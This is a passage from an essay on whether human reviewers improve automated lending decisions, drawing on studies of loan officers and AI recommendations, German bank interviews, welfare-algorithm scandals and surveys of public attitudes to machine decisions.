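The correction is illegal in the United States, for a substantive reason. Suppose a model gives a man and a woman with identical files a default probability of 10.5 per cent. Among people with such files, 10.5 per cent of men default but only 9.5 per cent of women. If a bank ignores gender and has a cut-off of 10 per cent, it will refuse them both, and the woman can complain that her real risk is low enough for a loan. If the bank takes gender into account, it will lend to her and refuse the man, who can complain that the bank turned him down for being male when his record is the same as hers.

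Both complaints rest on a reasonable idea of fairness. One is that people with the same file should get the same answer, whatever their race or gender, and the other is that people who pose the same risk should pay the same price. A lender can satisfy both only if its file contains everything that makes the groups' risks differ. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in how much family and friends can help them in a bad month, but they do not know whether this explains the errors or how a lender would measure it.

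The correction would also help one disadvantaged group and hurt another. With race and gender in the model, approvals would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for black applicants, whose interest rates would go up by 0.8 points. Someone could coherently want to correct the error for women and leave the one that favours black borrowers, perhaps to make up for past discrimination, but they would have to defend that exception for reasons other than accuracy.

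More data will not settle which idea should take priority, and it would be odd for the choice to depend on which underwriter handles the file. Congress has largely made that choice for American lenders. Its fair lending laws of 1968 and 1974 bar them from using race or gender, because legislators were concerned that loan officers might abuse that information. Yet courts have also read the laws as forbidding neutral practices that produce price gaps unrelated to creditworthiness, so the uncorrected model might be unlawful too. Legislators would have to decide whether the law should allow a correction. In the meantime, a lender's managers can decide whether to measure the errors and look for other information that would reduce them.

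### What loan officers see and miss

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, analysed more than 30,000 loans that a large Chinese lender made to small businesses from 2011 to 2015. The records show in some detail how loan officers use what they know. The lender had no algorithm and charged every business about the same interest rate, so the officers' main decision was how much to lend. They read a borrower's file, made telephone calls and chose an amount.

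Liu trained a model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then calculated that giving larger amounts to the borrowers it rated safest among the rest would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38 per cent. The calculation changes only the size of loans the lender made, so it avoids guessing about people the lender refused, but it still requires guessing how borrowers would have handled a different amount.

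The officers made poor use of the loan files. The model found 147 facts that helped to predict repayment, whereas each officer used between 25 and 56. Officers also cut loans by more than was justified when a file contained striking bad news, such as a very large negative figure in a firm's accounts. Such figures did signal a higher risk of default, since they appeared in the files of 28.1 per cent of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8 per cent of those who did not.

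The officers did better at gathering information by telephone. Liu built another model of each officer, which imitated how that officer used the file, and treated whatever the model could not explain about the officer's decisions as soft information. This unexplained part strongly predicted how the loans turned out, so the officers must have been learning something useful. They also gathered more soft information after seeing something striking. The car buyer's missed payments would probably make such an officer too pessimistic about her, but would also make the officer more likely to phone her and hear about her illness.

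### Loan officers who decide after an AI

Liu's findings suggest leaving the file to a machine and the conversation to a person. Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in eastern China that works roughly this way. Its officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to the middle of 2023. Then regulators capped the company's interest rates at 24 per cent, so the AI could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition also pushed the company towards customers whose records showed less about them. The company brought officers back. The AI now analyses over 20,000 facts and recommends whether to lend and on what terms. A randomly assigned officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

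The officers were more generous than the AI. On 18,490 loans approved in 2024, they granted an average credit line of about 162,000 yuan at 14.5 per cent interest, while the AI had recommended 127,000 yuan at 18.2 per cent. The AI had recommended against lending in 61 per cent of these cases. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, and that the AI's would have earned 12,109. The officers reduced the profit on about 43 per cent of the loans.

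Chen and colleagues then looked for circumstances in which officers did better or worse. The average officer raised the lender's profit by 0.2 per cent of the money lent. The table shows how much each circumstance changed this figure, in percentage points.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| The officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.5 |
| The officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.4 |
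| The officer wrote unusually long comments | +0.4 |
| An existing client or acquaintance had recommended the borrower | +0.2 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.0 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in the number of loans approved | −0.7 |
| The officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.5 |
| The borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
| The officer decided just before or after a public holiday | −0.4 |
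| The officer decided at the busiest hours of the day | −0.2 |

The first four rows fit the results of Costello and colleagues' trial with suppliers, where people helped most when public information was scarce. One officer wrote that a borrower's rising debts came mainly from renovating a family home, and that the work was finished. The AI had data on the debts but presumably not on the reason for them.

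The losses from shared origins suggest favouritism, and those from falling behind colleagues suggest pressure to approve. Chen and colleagues treat the requests for documents and the borrowers with other loans as signs of algorithm aversion, arguing that officers should have known the AI was better at complicated cases. This is doubtful for borrowers with other loans, the largest effect in the table, because having several loans is a fact about the borrower, and an officer could handle such cases badly without distrusting the AI. The two timing measures are meant to capture tiredness and have smaller effects.

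In July 2024 the company began giving default rates the same weight as the number of approvals when it judged its officers. Before then, it had not formally considered the quality of their loans. After the change, officers' knowledge of a borrower's family and business prospects added more to profit, and sharing a home province with the borrower no longer clearly did harm. But the losses that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion and tiredness grew. With more at stake, officers may have trusted their own judgement more, including when they should not have.

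The comparison with the AI is less reliable than it appears from these figures, because nobody knows how the AI's loans would have turned out. Chen and colleagues assume that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. In a discussion of their work, Liu objected that this assumption hides the worst human mistakes. Suppose the AI recommends a loan of 100,000 yuan, an officer grants 200,000, and the borrower defaults because the payments are too high. The calculation treats the smaller loan as a default too, so it counts against the AI a loss that the officer caused.

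The data also leave out refused applicants, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping their records. This means they include no one whom an officer wrongly turned away. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely refuse people whom the AI would approve. Liu pointed out that officers may approve doubtful applicants mainly when they have heard something encouraging about them. Soft information would then look more valuable than it is, because the sample excludes applicants whom officers refused despite hearing such things.

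The officers' advantage also came mainly from lending more. Their credit lines were 27 per cent larger than the AI's recommendations, but the estimated profit was only 9 per cent higher. When Chen and colleagues assumed that people would have borrowed the same amount under either decision, up to the AI's limit, most of the findings on soft information and algorithm aversion became too weak to be reliable. Larger loans are not always good for borrowers. The company nearly always recovers its money eventually, but its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives, friends and business partners to shame the borrower into paying, and a loan repaid this way is recorded as a success.

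## What human reviewers do in practice

Loan records show what employees decided, but not how much freedom they had. An underwriter who approves everyone the computer recommends may agree with it every time, or may not be allowed to overrule it. Lawyers and engineers say a person has meaningful human control when they have enough information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. To find out whether lenders' employees have this control, researchers need to ask them.

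### The front desk and the risk analyst

Züger and colleagues studied German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then conducted 13 interviews with a total of 19 people. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from management to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, and staff of the financial supervisor BaFin and of Schufa, a German credit bureau.

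The researchers found many people involved at different points in the process, though they had begun by looking for one person who responds to one machine's recommendation, as regulation tends to assume. Managers set the lending rules and IT staff program them. An adviser at the front desk helps the customer complete the application, a risk analyst reviews doubtful cases, and auditors check the process later. Schufa's staff design a score that the bank uses in its own assessment. Applicants also play a part, since those who apply online have to fit their circumstances into the form without help.

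Only the adviser and the analyst work directly with the recommendation on a particular application, and the analyst has much more discretion. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the same research, reports that advisers have practically no discretion when the system shows a green or red light. When the light is yellow, they can add a recommendation, but the analyst need not follow it. The analyst sees all the information the bank has, can set aside the system's rating and, according to the interviewees, usually decides only one or two cases a day.

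At such a bank, an expert would spend several hours on the car buyer's case if it got a yellow light. If it got a red light, she would meet an adviser who might sympathise but could not approve the loan. The bank would reconsider her case only if the adviser identified it as exceptional or she expressly asked.

The systems behind these lights still run on handwritten rules, but some of the people who work with them were unsure what kind of system they were using. René Stephan, who advises business customers at HypoVereinsbank, thought the bank's system was probably AI. An employee who wrongly believes a system has learned from a vast number of loans may hesitate to question a red light based only on a crude rule about current income.

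Stephan described a case where such a rule went wrong. A man close to retirement had accepted a severance payment that would easily support him for the ten months until his pension began, but the system treated him as having no income. In another case, parents on parental leave got a home loan after a clerk told Stephan to process the application by hand. Züger and colleagues call this "special case handling" and regard it as one of the most valuable things people do in lending.

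In both cases the employee improved the prediction by supplying a fact the form had no place for, without having to decide whether anyone deserved mercy. A bank could get some of the same benefit by adding a box for future income. Experience can also mislead employees. Stephan described credit staff who refused a sound customer because someone else in the same industry had once defaulted. A researcher told the interviewers that one bank will turn down even a consumer loan that looks good on paper if the employee has a bad gut feeling.

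The clearest act of conscience described in the interviews went against the bank's interests. A debt counsellor recalled that a bank adviser had told a client in confidence, though he or she was not supposed to, that the client could no longer manage the debts and should find out how to declare insolvency. The counsellor admired what the adviser did but thought it was probably rare.

Züger and colleagues list 14 factors that affect how well employees decide, seven about the people and seven about the technology. Several help to explain why such acts might be rare. Sales targets encourage employees to lend too freely, while fear of blame for a default encourages them to refuse. And because a bank finds out which loans go bad but not which refusals were mistaken, an employee who wants to avoid blame has good reason to accept a red light. Some interviewees named age discrimination as a problem,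 while others said the partly automated process did not discriminate, and people who believe that are unlikely to look for discrimination.

The researchers conclude that human knowledge is indispensable at the current level of automation, but their interviews show only that the present forms and rules have gaps and that employees sometimes fill them. The researchers did not compare the results of decisions with and without human involvement, and suggest that others should. The examples of the severance payment, the parental leave and the unlucky industry all come from Stephan, as the German account makes clear, so they show what an employee can do but not how often employees do it.

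### Nine reasons to have a person there

A bank may have reasons to keep a front-desk employee who cannot overturn an automated refusal. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine possible roles for a human in an automated process, and one person may fill several of them. They complain that policymakers who require a human rarely say what the human is for.

| Role | What the person is there to do |
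|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people the decision affects |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision, or take the blame for it |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risks |
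| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people use the system and understand its results |

Most people who want a human to make the ethical judgements are thinking of the corrective role, but only part of that role requires moral judgement. A reviewer needs it to decide that a sound general rule would be unjust in a particular case, but needs only care to correct a mistyped income. The justificatory and dignitary roles also concern ethics, but an employee can explain a refusal or treat a customer with respect without having decided anything. The stand-in and warm-body roles may not help the applicant.

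The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision must understand it but need not be able to change it. Someone who takes the blame only has to be present. Crootof and her co-authors borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs legal and moral blame, sometimes without having had any real influence. They call the person a "moral crumple zone" if taking the blame also shields the system and the people who designed or bought it.

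One example is the American destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. A display showed which station was steering the ship, but in type so small that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system.

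A front-desk adviser who tells the car buyer about a red light mostly has the interface role, although the buyer might reasonably think the adviser was the one who refused her. Züger and colleagues propose special case handling as a tenth role. It resembles part of the corrective role, which Crootof and colleagues illustrate with a doctor who adjusts a treatment's estimated risk because the patient, a Jehovah's Witness, will not accept a blood transfusion. But the doctor adjusts the system's answer, while the bank clerk who processed the parents' loan by hand bypassed the system, which a clerk can do only if the bank still allows manual processing.

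### Ethical work before anyone applies

Much of the ethical work in lending takes place while a lender designs and tests its model, before using it on applicants. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who do or oversee this work in the United States, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Every interviewee at a lender subject to the fair lending laws described a team dedicated to preventing discrimination.

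The team usually begins by asking how directly a model affects customers. It then reviews the facts the model uses, which some lenders sort into green, yellow and red lists. Green facts have a clear connection with creditworthiness, yellow ones need more study, and red ones may not go into the model. Race and any obvious proxy for it are on the red list.

Models that approve or price loans get a further test, which compares their results for different groups. One common measure, the adverse impact ratio, is one group's approval rate divided by another's. In the example near the start, the lender approved 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, so the ratio is 50 ÷ 80, or about 0.63.

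When a test shows a large gap, many lenders search for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts about as well with a smaller gap. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which the team removes one fact at a time and retrains the model. Suppose that removing the time an applicant has spent at one address raises approvals in group B from 50 to 60, leaves group A's at 80 and barely affects accuracy. The ratio rises to 0.75, and ten more people in group B get loans without depending on an underwriter's sympathy.

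Several interviewees thought this method was too weak for complex models, in which other facts can presumably make up for the missing one. A few lenders had gone much further, building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

How much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce a gap is an ethical question, but the fairness team seldom makes the final decision. Executives can reject the team's advice and accept the legal risk. Some lenders would tolerate no loss of performance. One interviewee said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in a model's ability to rank borrowers as meaningful. Another pointed out that a lender might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 per cent as it aged before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to make the model fairer. A lender could reply that retraining ends the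 first loss, while the second continues for as long as the fairer model is in use. Even so, a lender that accepts the first loss can't easily argue that a tiny loss is intolerable.

People at this stage can also lack information. Many lenders keep data on race away from the people who build models, so that nobody uses it to make lending decisions. Some also withhold the results of the fairness tests, so a builder may hear only that the model has to change, not what is wrong with it. One lender gives its builders an automatic bias check but limits how often they can run it, to keep them from working out the hidden data by trial and error. An engineer tried to bring the builders and testers together but failed, and left the company partly for that reason.

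Interviewees said that supervision kept the work going. Bank examiners inspect lenders routinely, whether or not they suspect anything, while the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly waits for complaints. Routine inspection suits a problem that applicants can hardly see, since the car buyer cannot know how often her bank refuses creditworthy people like her. One interviewee's institution worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. Interviewees also used moral persuasion, and one described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

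Examinations also limited how much effort lenders made. Lenders tested mainly for race and sex because that seemed to satisfy examiners, although the law protects other characteristics too. Some put more work into documents defending a gap between groups than into reducing it. An interviewee at one bank said the bank often did not test models built on ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify them.

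Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and the interviewees may have described their own employers too kindly, although they volunteered plenty of unflattering information. More seriously, the findings may already be out of date. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of lenders, changed its rules so that they no longer cover neutral practices with unequal effects. If fear of examiners was the main reason for the testing, some lenders may now do less of it.

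### Reviewers who stop noticing errors

Even a lender that tests its model well needs somebody to notice when one applicant's credit report contains another person's bankruptcy. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reported that bank leaders and industry observers were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which inattentive workers miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. These worries don't show how many errors bank staff miss, but they fit the hints of declining effort in the recruitment experiment.

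Reviewers may also see less of the original material than they used to. Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, spoke to accounting advisers who said that banks use AI for routine work on loan files, such as refreshing a borrower's credit score, while people still decide how much to set aside for bad loans. That decision concerns a bank's reserves, not its applicants, but an underwriter who relied on a file prepared this way would be in much the same position as the bankers who read AI-drafted loan memos.

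The German risk analysts are probably less likely to become complacent. They see only one or two cases a day, all of which the system could not settle, so they don't see a long run of correct answers that could make them less careful. An employee who has to confirm hundreds of green lights is at much greater risk of complacency.

### Two benefits scandals

Some of the most detailed evidence about failed human review comes from welfare programs, because official inquiries can obtain internal documents and question the people responsible.

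The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score childcare benefit claims by their risk of error or fraud, and officials then reviewed the claims with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised a claimant's score, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no information about why a claim had scored high. A missing signature could therefore easily seem to confirm the suspicion.

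The officials could demand documents and stop payments, but they had little power to be lenient. The authority read the law strictly, and the courts upheld that reading for years. A parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros because of small mistakes. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the Dutch parliamentary committee's report on the scandal, blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. Pressure to process files quickly cannot be the whole explanation either, because some disputes lasted for years. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

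If officials had known the reasons for a score, they might have noticed that nationality was among them. They might also have judged more fairly if they had read each file before learning that the model had flagged it. But even with better review, a parent who had made a small mistake would still have had to repay everything. That parent needed a rule that matched the repayment to the mistake. Many other victims came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. Those investigations did not depend on the model's scores, so a better model would not have protected them.

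Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, went wrong in a different way, by removing most of the investigation that officials used to do. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the government compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Before the scheme, an official would investigate a mismatch and could ask an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, if the person did not supply evidence to the contrary, the system spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

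Suppose someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight. All 13 reports from the second half then look false, and the government demands some of the benefits back.

A typical Robodebt case had no human reviewer, because no official had to check the figures before the demand went out. The existing staff would not have had time to check them, because the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's height. The 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

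Here the old arrangement would have helped a great deal, since an official with a set of payslips could see at once that the averages were wrong, but it would have needed far more staff or far fewer cases. Having an employee approve averaged debts on a screen would have achieved little. The government could also have stopped the scheme before it began, because departmental lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income this way did not comply with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, later warned senior officials that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe, but like Palmen she had no authority to end what she recognised as wrong, and the scheme continued.

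A third case, from Michigan, allows a rough comparison of decisions made with and without human review. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Among accusations that a person had reviewed, 44 per cent were still wrong. The reviewers may have received different kinds of cases, so review may not explain the whole difference. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

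Failures like these are a poor guide to how often human review works, because governments do not hold inquiries when an official corrects a file or an automated system pays everyone the right amount. Inquiries also look for someone to blame, and may settle on whoever was closest to the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the causes of such failures often lie outside the reviewer's control, and warns against scapegoating reviewers. The Dutch and Australian inquiries largely avoided this by looking at the people who had designed and defended the policies.

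Lending also differs from benefits in ways that affect what a reviewer can do. If the bank refuses the car buyer, she can try another bank, whereas a parent in the Netherlands had no other tax authority to go to. But a wrong refusal is harder to prove. People whom Robodebt accused could in principle use old payslips to disprove the demand for money, while no document can prove that the car buyer would have repaid. A lender could therefore make the same mistake thousands of times without anyone having the evidence to start an inquiry.

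## Whether applicants want, or are owed, a human decision

A refused applicant can rarely prove that she would have repaid, so it may matter more to her whether a person or a machine turned her down. She may prefer a person, or she may think the bank owes her a person's decision even if a machine would have decided just as well. Wanting a human decision doesn't imply being owed one, or the reverse. People want many things that a bank has no duty to give them, and a defendant is owed a trial even if he would rather skip it.

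### Machines and moral decisions

Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), ran nine studies with Americans and Canadians recruited online. In most of them, each participant read about one decision-maker, either human or machine, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to decide.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.3 | 2.8 |
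| Parole | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| A drone strike | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.4 | 2.7 |

People seem to object to machines for reasons besides expecting worse results. In the last row, participants knew that the operation had succeeded and still rated the machine lower. The gap for the drone strike was also about the same whether the missile killed a terrorist or four children.

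Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. In the parole study, participants rated a human committee 3.9 out of 5 for abilities such as thinking and planning, and a computer 2.7. For the ability to feel, the scores were 3.7 and 1.2. These differences statistically explained much of the gap in acceptability, but this evidence is only correlational. When the researchers gave a machine an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, its score for feeling rose from 1.1 to 2.0, but people found its decisions hardly more acceptable. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine that appears to feel also unnerves people. Alternatively, the lack of feeling may matter less than they supposed.

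People were much happier for a machine to advise than to decide. Asked who should decide about the surgery, 64 out of 100 chose a doctor advised by a machine, 32 chose a doctor alone and four chose the machine alone. Greater accuracy also made the machine more acceptable, but only when people could compare decision-makers. When the doctor and the machine were both right 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of participants chose the machine, but 72 per cent chose it when it was right 95 per cent of the time. Participants who read about only one decision-maker found the 95 per cent machine no more acceptable than the 75 per cent one. Loan applicants are usually in the same position, because they deal with one bank and never see how its model's error rate compares with its underwriters'.

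Familiarity may also reduce the aversion. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment by Christian Terwiesch, Lennart Meincke and Gideon Nave, in which nearly 650 people considered dilemmas from the New York Times ethics column. Of those who saw only a dilemma, 72 per cent said they would not prefer advice from an AI. Others read both the columnist's answer and an AI's. Of those who knew which was which, 53 per cent favoured the columnist's, compared with 46 per cent of those who did not know. Part of the fall may come from the different questions, because the first group said whose advice they would want and the others said which answer was more useful.

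Applicants may mind machines less than these participants did, because a loan is not a matter of life and death and many people think of lending as arithmetic. The human alternatives were also more appealing than those in lending. The parole committee consisted of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, whereas the car buyer's application would go to an underwriter with many others to review and perhaps a sales target.

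### What borrowers say

Surveys about loans show a similar preference, although the answers depend heavily on the wording. The consultancy PwC (2026) found that three out of four consumers wanted a human involved in loan approvals and closings. "Involved" could mean that an underwriter decides or that someone goes through the paperwork at the end. Yet half of the borrowers in the survey said AI had helped them make a borrowing decision, and only 28 per cent expected to avoid it for their next loan.

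In a 2026 survey by the property data company Cotality, 55 per cent of American buyers preferred to work with a person to secure a mortgage, up from 46 per cent a year earlier (HousingWire, 2026). Across all the countries surveyed, 48 per cent considered AI reliable for making fair lending decisions. National Mortgage News' *9 in 10 buyers OK sharing financial data with AI, survey finds* reports that 89 per cent of prospective buyers would give a lender's AI tool their financial information in exchange for advice. The two findings are compatible, since someone can gladly let a machine compare mortgages and still want a person to decide whether she gets one. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar pattern, with people more open to AI assisting in some high-stakes decisions than making them alone.

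These lending surveys come from companies with something to sell, but British surveys by public bodies and research institutes also show unease. In the UK government's earlier *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people chose between pairs of uses for AI. They disliked using it to assess a person's risk of failing to repay a loan, but favoured using it to identify people who need financial support. Both uses require a machine to examine someone's finances, so some of the opposition may be to refusing people loans rather than to using machines. A later survey covered seven uses, including assessing loan repayment risk, and concern had risen since 2022–23 about five of the six that could be compared, according to the research organisation NatCen. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72 per cent of that survey's nationally representative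 sample of 3,513 UK residents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Many people who distrust an automated decision might therefore accept a safeguard other than a human underwriter.

### A banker behind the advice

People's survey answers may not match what they do with money. In the savings-bank trial by Yang and colleagues, German customers decided whether to invest in other people's personal loans. They were in the lender's position, not the applicant's, but the trial shows how people respond when a person backs a machine's judgement.

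The researchers first had 27 bankers assess ten loans each, with the help of a model's risk ratings. The bankers had the final say on whether to recommend investing and departed from the model's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases. Their recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the autumn of 2021, the researchers gave customers at two branches €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, with a chance that one of their decisions would be paid out in real money. The analysis covers 130 customers. They made each decision once, received advice and decided again. The researchers told them, at random, that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. In the last case, the researchers didn't mention that the banker had used an AI.

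Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when the banker and the AI gave it together than when the AI gave it alone. The gap was 21 points for riskier loans and was not significant for safer ones. Concealing the AI's involvement made no significant difference.

Following the advice was generally profitable, because it was right for seven of the ten loans whether it came from the banker or the AI. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers advised by the banker ended up with 45 per cent more than those advised by the AI. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to avoiding heavy losses, so the average gain in euros was probably smaller.

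Yang and colleagues attribute the banker's influence to emotional trust, especially among people who were unsure of their own decisions. An expectation of better advice does not seem to explain it. In an online follow-up, people guessed beforehand that a banker alone would be right less than 70 per cent of the time. Everyone received identical advice and was told it was right about 70 per cent of the time, but people still followed it more when a banker was involved.

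The bankers spent about ten minutes on ten loans, so about a minute of human attention per loan was enough to reassure customers. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would lead people to follow bad advice. In lending, it could also stop a wrongly refused applicant from appealing, because she believes somebody considered her case.

Giving people the human decision they prefer can also leave them worse off. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts how the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective model for locating defective water pipes in 2018. People then chose where to dig and found far fewer bad pipes. A lender could respect the preference by letting applicants choose between a human and an automated decision and telling them how often each is wrong. But the claim that a lender must offer a human decision needs an argument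 about what applicants are owed.

### Being considered as an individual

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be, and that automated decisions neglect whatever is hard to quantify. Their view rests on an idea of respect. When the bank refuses the car buyer because 12 per cent of people with records like hers default, one can object that it has judged a group she belongs to, and that respect requires somebody to consider her as an individual.

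However, underwriters generalise too. One who forgives the missed payments because the buyer was ill relies on a belief about how people behave once they recover. A model may also use far more facts about the buyer than an underwriter has time to read. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, sees no general objection to using population-wide evidence for predictions, since governments already rely on it when they require seat belts or vaccinations. But Huq accepts that machines may be unsuited to assigning blame for past acts. On that view, an applicant whom the bank accuses of fraud has a stronger claim to be judged on individual evidence than one it considers a poor risk.

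The argument also assumes that a human decision is respectful. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who worked without a machine spent about 20 seconds on each applicant, too little time to consider a whole person. Huq points out that people can feel humiliated when a powerful stranger examines their failings, ranks them quickly and perhaps dislikes them. Some people find a chatbot therapist easier to talk to because they don't feel judged, and an applicant ashamed of her debts might prefer a form for the same reason. Even Solove and Matsumi accept that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output.

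This is a good argument against the view that adding a hurried reviewer to the end of an automated process shows applicants respect, but it does not show that applicants are owed no consideration. A German risk analyst who spends half a day on one file and telephones the applicant gives her consideration she would not get from a score, and many people would value that even if the decision were the same.

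Perhaps respect can guide how the decision is designed, whether a person or a machine makes it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that people are entitled to have a decision-maker seriously consider that a rule may not fit them. Whether a rule meets this standard depends on how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is for her and how much harm a mistake would do. The car buyer's bank does poorly on the first, because its form has no place for the reason she missed her payments. It could do better by adding a question to the form or having an underwriter phone her. The more a refusal would hurt her, the more the bank should do to find out whether she is an exception.

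### Someone to answer for the refusal

Suppose a learned model gives lower scores to people who apply late at night, because such applicants defaulted more often in the past. Nobody at the bank chose this pattern or knows about it, and a nurse who applies after a late shift is refused a loan because of it. It seems unfair to blame the engineers for something they could not foresee, and it makes no sense to blame the model. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that as learning machines become less predictable to the people who build and run them, there will be harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He called this a responsibility gap. One way to close the gap is to require a person to make each decision and answer for it.

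But the bank can be responsible for the refusal without having foreseen it. A bank cannot foresee everything its loan officers will do either, and we don't excuse it when one of them turns away a customer for a bad reason. The bank's managers decided to use a machine-learning model, chose the data and could have tested what the model had learned. If they did not test it, they are at fault for that. If they tested it carefully and still missed the pattern, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the bank can still owe the nurse an apology, a new decision and compensation. The same is true when a careful underwriter makes an honest mistake.

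Adding a reviewer can even make it harder to hold the right people responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An employee might have to confirm 300 refusals a day without being able to see why the model made any of them. If someone then discovers the night-time pattern, the bank can say that a trained member of staff approved every refusal. The nurse is left with the wrong person to blame, and the managers who could have prevented the mistake are better protected than they were without a reviewer.

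Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are generally unable to provide the oversight expected of them, so requiring it creates a false sense of security and lets government agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability for faulty systems. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm beforehand and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work.

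The person responsible for a refusal needs the power to change the model and enough information to see when it needs changing. In most banks, that person is a senior manager. The applicant also needs a way to reach them and get a proper reply.

### Hearing a plea

A person can listen to an applicant and make an exception, whereas a scorecard uses only what its designers put into it. Huq discusses a case from O'Neil's book in which an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it.

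Taylor needed someone to correct a fact, but other people accept that the facts are right and ask for mercy. Huq thinks the hope of mercy is a poor basis for a right, because mercy is by definition something nobody is entitled to. That seems right about mercy, but the car buyer need not be asking for it. She could argue that it is unjust to penalise her twice for an illness. If she is right, the bank owes the same leniency to everyone in her position, so it has reason to change its rule as well as its decision in her case.

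True and false pleas about facts sound alike, and the people who make them are not a random selection. Huq expects wealth, education and social class to predict who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives the example of a system that grades pupils. If mainly wealthy parents contest low grades that their children deserved, and the reviewing teachers give in, more grades will be wrong than before the appeals.

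Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants and 100 of the refusals are mistaken. Forty of those 100 people appeal, and so do 200 of the 900 whom the bank was right to refuse. If the reviewer accepts 60 per cent of the sound appeals and 15 per cent of the unsound ones, the bank corrects 24 mistakes and makes 30 new ones. If the bank asks for evidence, such as a hospital letter, and the reviewer then accepts only 5 per cent of the unsound appeals, it makes 10 new mistakes, fewer than the 24 it corrects. In both cases, the 60 people who were wrongly refused and did not appeal are still refused.

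A lender can reduce the advantage of applicants who argue well by inviting everyone to explain a missed payment, offering a few standard reasons to choose from and asking for the same proof each time. The car buyer would then not need to be good at writing letters or even know that she could appeal. But no list will include everything that can happen to people, so there is still a case for letting applicants explain unexpected circumstances to a person who can act on them.

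### A right to a well-calibrated machine

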